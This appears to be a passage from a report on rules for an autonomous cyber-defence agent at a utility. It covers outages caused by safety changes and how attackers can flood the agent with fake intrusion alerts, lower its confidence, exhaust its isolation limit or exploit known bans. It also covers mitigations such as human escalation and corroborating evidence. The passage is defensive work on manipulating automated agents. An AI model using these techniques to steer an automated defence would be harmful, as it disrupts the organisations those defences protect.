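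Cloudflare believes that these rules would have prevented both of its 2025 outages, which is plausible, but the claim is made in hindsight. A later outage, on 20 February 2026, came from a new automated task for removing customers' internet addresses from the network. Cloudflare (2026) acknowledged that engineers had written the task as part of its safety programme, to replace a risky manual procedure. Changes meant to improve safety therefore need to go through the same tests and stages as any other change.

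### Attackers who know the rules

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) treats faking the signs of an intrusion as an attack technique in its own right, because it can make an automated defence shut out its own organisation. This can happen even when the agent follows every rule.

Such an attack lowers *p*, which weakens the case for acting. Suppose 95 of every 100 alerts normally concern an infected machine. If an attacker adds 95 convincing false alerts, only 95 of 195 are correct, and *p* falls from 95% to 49%. That is well above the threshold for the cheap machine but far below the 91% needed for the expensive one. A threshold set from last year's alerts won't reflect this change until somebody measures *p* again.

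Limits and bans also make the agent's behaviour predictable. False alarms could use up R4's allowance of 20 isolations before a real infection spreads, and an intruder on a control server knows that R2 will keep the server connected. Removing R2 or R4 would be worse, since they protect the plant and the office from the agent's mistakes. The utility can instead have a person take over where the agent has to stop. An infection on a control server should wake the plant engineer, and reaching the isolation limit should alert the analyst as well as the duty manager, because someone may be triggering false alarms deliberately.

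Requiring evidence from separate sources makes false alarms harder to produce. In the QNET case, two detection engines had raised alerts before Defender acted. The utility should also restrict access to its rules and thresholds, but assume a patient attacker can infer some of them by watching how the agent responds. If the agent's log shows a series of small false alarms that each stop just short of a limit, the analyst should treat them as a possible attack and reconsider the limit.
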